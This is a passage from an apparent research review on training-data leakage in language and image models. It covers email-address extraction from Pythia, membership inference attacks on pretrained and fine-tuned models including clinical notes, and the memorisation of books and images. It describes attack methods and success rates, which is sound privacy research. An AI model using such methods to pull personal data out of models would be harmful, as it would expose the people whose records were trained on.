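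*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how many email addresses from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pythia models' training data, the models reproduce. The researchers listed 86,689 addresses that appear in those emails. They gave each model 5,000 prompts that contained no text from any real email, and counted the distinct addresses from the list in the output. The averages over three runs were 1 address at 70 million parameters, 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. Larger models wrote more addresses in total, and a greater share of them were real, rising from 0.3% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest.

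Increasing model size ninefold, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave about 40 times as many real addresses. The rise seems gentler in bigger models, as in the table above. GPT-Neo 1.3B reproduced 172 real addresses, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on the same text, reproduced 374.

The models in these experiments differ in size but were trained on the same data, so the results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of having more parameters per token. The Pythia models that Lesci and colleagues used were trained on 207 billion tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 17 for the largest.

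### Membership inference on pretrained models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the likelihood-ratio attack while varying model size and the amount of training text. The attack needs many reference models, so it takes too much compute to run on most language models. To run it, they trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web documents each. They measured the attack mainly by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

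When every model trained on the same 8.3 million documents, the attack found more members as the models grew. When the training text grew with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter and one pass through the data, the steady rise disappeared. The AUC was 0.592 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at 1 billion. This supports the view that leakage depends on parameters relative to data rather than on size alone, though not cleanly, because Hayes and colleagues expected leakage to stay level across sizes and couldn't explain why it fluctuated.

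Repeating the training data affected the AUC more than model size did. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data. When the same model was trained for two passes on half the data, it processed the same number of tokens but had an AUC of 0.744. Ten passes raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million documents and was lower for both smaller and larger datasets. This seems to contradict Morris and colleagues, who found that leakage falls steadily as a dataset grows. The results probably differ because Hayes and colleagues made only one pass over the data. A model trained on 50,000 documents in a single pass gets few updates and learns very little, whereas Morris and colleagues trained for many steps on every dataset.

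The models in that study are small, and their training is simpler than a commercial model's. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the test on a real training recipe. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's original training in the original order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. These came in 7,814 pairs matched for type, length and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The Allen Institute had already released the original model, so the researchers could compare two models whose training data differed only in the replaced text.

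For documents that the model saw only once, training raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The document from the training data gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that the attack couldn't reliably identify individual members. Even with the original model as a perfect reference, the AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the attack found 3.8% of members. If one in 500 candidate documents were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that threshold would be non-members. Attacks without a reference model had an AUC of at most 0.57.

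With a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack found 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of research papers, again at a false positive rate of 1%. Collections were much easier to identify than single documents, since the small gains add up while much of the random variation cancels out. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect, four times out of five, that a model had trained on a collection. This doesn't help an attacker who wants to know about a single document, such as one patient's letter, but a publisher could use such a test on its articles if it also held similar articles that the developer hadn't used.

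Later training as an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found in the chatbot.

### How serious the threat is

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set five conditions for a real threat:

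- Membership must reveal something sensitive about an identifiable person.
- The target must not be heavily overfitted. They allow a generalisation gap of up to 10 points.
- It must be accurate enough that somebody would use it, within 5% of the best known accuracy.
- At least 95% of the records the attack flags must be members, when one candidate in ten is a member.
- The attack must be affordable.

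No attack met all of them. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, 27 involved heavily overfitted models.

More fundamentally, they argue that these attacks reveal little. If the training set covers only part of a population, the attacker may have found somebody else with the same known characteristics, so the target can plausibly deny being in it. If it covers the whole population, the target's membership is already known. They conclude that these attacks make it hard to justify defences that reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy.

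The first half of that argument depends on how much the attacker already knows. Age and sex match thousands of people, but a full set of blood results probably matches only one person. Jebreel and colleagues consider such detailed knowledge implausible, but the employer of a patient at the HIV clinic could have those results from an insurance form.

The review's conditions are also stricter than an attacker needs. Under its assumptions, one attack it classes as unreliable raises the probability that a flagged shopper was in the training set from 10% to 82%, and an employer or insurer could well act on that. The review counts any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, but if the hospital's network takes a minute to train, training 256 of them takes about four hours. The review therefore gives good reason to distrust attack figures from badly overfitted networks,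 but weaker reason to think that a small network trained on patient records is safe.

The sceptical case is stronger for large language models, although the review didn't cover them. If one in ten candidates were a member, only about 30% of the candidates that Banaei and colleagues' attack flagged at its 1% false positive rate would be members, and the attack used a reference model that no real attacker would have.

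### Why a few records leak so much

Membership tests and extraction tests sample different records. In a membership test, researchers usually pick documents at random, and most of those appeared once in the training data. An extraction test collects text that the model reproduces, most of which appeared many times in the training data.

Across all 63 runs of Makhlouf and colleagues' experiment, the models reproduced 2.1% of the 86,689 addresses. They reproduced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the training data (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (27%). An address in somebody's email signature gets copied into every message and quoted reply, so its owner's risk is far higher than the 2.1% average. Phone numbers followed the same pattern.

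Repetition also makes membership inference easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted research papers into the training data several times, the effect on a paper's probability grew in proportion to the number of copies. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. The figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each, but the detection rate rises steeply with each doubling.

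A training record can also be easy to detect but hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 documents that their attack ranked as most likely to be in a model's training set, and 713 of them were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the most exposed training document, this probability was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating those tokens.

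Detecting that a passage was in the training data depends on how much training changed its probability, while extracting it depends on the probability itself. Suppose a passage of 50 tokens has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ before the model trains on it. If training raises the probability of each token by 2%, the passage becomes about three times as likely. An attacker with a good reference model might notice the change, but no one will ever see the model write the passage. The hospital therefore can't infer much about membership from a low extraction rate, or about a letter copied onto 50 websites from a weak membership attack on random documents.

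The position of a document in training also matters. Among Banaei and colleagues' documents, those inserted early kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of training, while those inserted late kept up to 82%. But the late ones started with a smaller effect because the learning rate had fallen, so the two groups were about equally easy to detect at the end. This partly conflicts with Lesci and colleagues, who found the strongest traces in the most recent text. The two models' different learning-rate schedules may explain the discrepancy.

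### Books and photographs

The longest extracted texts are books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models hadn't memorised most books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could produce nearly the whole book word for word. The model has ample capacity for this. At about 3 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens would fill only one in 840,000 of its 70 billion parameters. Repetition in the training data is a likely cause, since famous books are widely quoted and copied online.

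Image generators also reproduce training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. They chose captions of images that appeared many times in its training data and, according to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), generated 500 pictures for each caption. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 94 copies confirmed by a strict similarity measure, or 109 by human inspection. Images with more duplicates were easier to extract. They also recovered 1,280 distinct images from generators trained on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, and these made up a much larger share of it. This required the training images for comparison and several models trained on different parts of the data. An outsider would have neither, so the CIFAR-10 figure is a better measure of what the models had stored than of the danger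 to the public.

### What can distort the counts

Removing duplicate documents from the training data didn't reduce the number of memorised strings extracted from the Pythia models, although it should reduce memorisation. Nasr and colleagues recovered 1.28 million distinct strings from the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter version and 1.31 million from the version trained on deduplicated text. One possible explanation is that the developers kept the total amount of training the same, so the model went through the smaller deduplicated collection about one and a half times and saw many of the remaining documents twice. Removing duplicate documents also leaves behind passages that recur in different documents, such as email signatures. Comparisons between models of different sizes are safer when the models trained on exactly the same text, as in Lesci and colleagues and Makhlouf and colleagues.

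For most commercial models, outsiders don't know what the training set contained. Nasr and colleagues therefore had to identify training data by looking for long matches between a model's output and their own web collection, which misses any memorised text that the collection lacks. This may explain some of the gap in measured memorisation between Mistral and Falcon, although they doubted that it could explain a tenfold difference.

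The problem is worse for membership tests. Many treat old documents as members and documents published after the model's training as non-members. The two groups differ in topic and style, and Banaei and colleagues cite work in which simple classifiers that never queried the model beat the published attacks. Similar documents in the training data can mislead even a careful test. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on research papers made unseen papers about 4% more probable per token, nearly twice the effect of training on a particular paper. An attacker without comparable non-members would mistake a document's subject for evidence that the model had trained on it.

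A model that has learned the format of an email address will produce plausible addresses indefinitely. With one set of prompts, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 distinct addresses per run, and only 27 of them were on Makhlouf and colleagues' list. An earlier study with the same model and prompts had reported 245 addresses without checking them against the training data. Even a match isn't proof of memorisation, because many Enron addresses follow the pattern of first name, dot, last name, and a model can guess a real one. The owner's contact details are exposed whether the address was guessed or memorised. Long matches avoid most of this problem, since a model is very unlikely to produce 50 arbitrary tokens by chance.

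**Fine-tuning.** Organisations that adapt a released model to their own documents usually have few documents, and the results for pretraining do not apply. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, fine-tuned several models on small datasets, including two of clinical notes, and attacked them by comparing each with its original version. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 across models and datasets.

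The simplest attack, which uses only the loss, gives the most direct comparison between fine-tuning and pretraining. It reached an AUC of 0.82 on Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on one set of clinical notes. On OLMo 2 1B, a model of about the same size, Banaei and colleagues found an AUC of 0.52 for documents that appeared once near the end of pretraining. The texts and training recipes also differ, so the amount of data does not explain the whole gap.

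At a false positive rate of 1%, Jawad and colleagues' own attack identified 43% of the notes used to fine-tune the Llama model. GPT-2 leaked less than the newer models on both medical datasets, perhaps because it has less capacity. Size made little difference between the two newer models. On the same notes, the attack had a slightly higher AUC on Qwen 3, which has 0.6 billion parameters, than on the larger Llama model (0.88 compared with 0.87), but it identified fewer training notes at the 1% false positive rate (38% compared with 43%). A hospital that fine-tunes a released model on 4,000 discharge letters also has far more parameters than tokens, and it can't treat the poor performance of attacks on pretrained models as evidence that its patients are safe.
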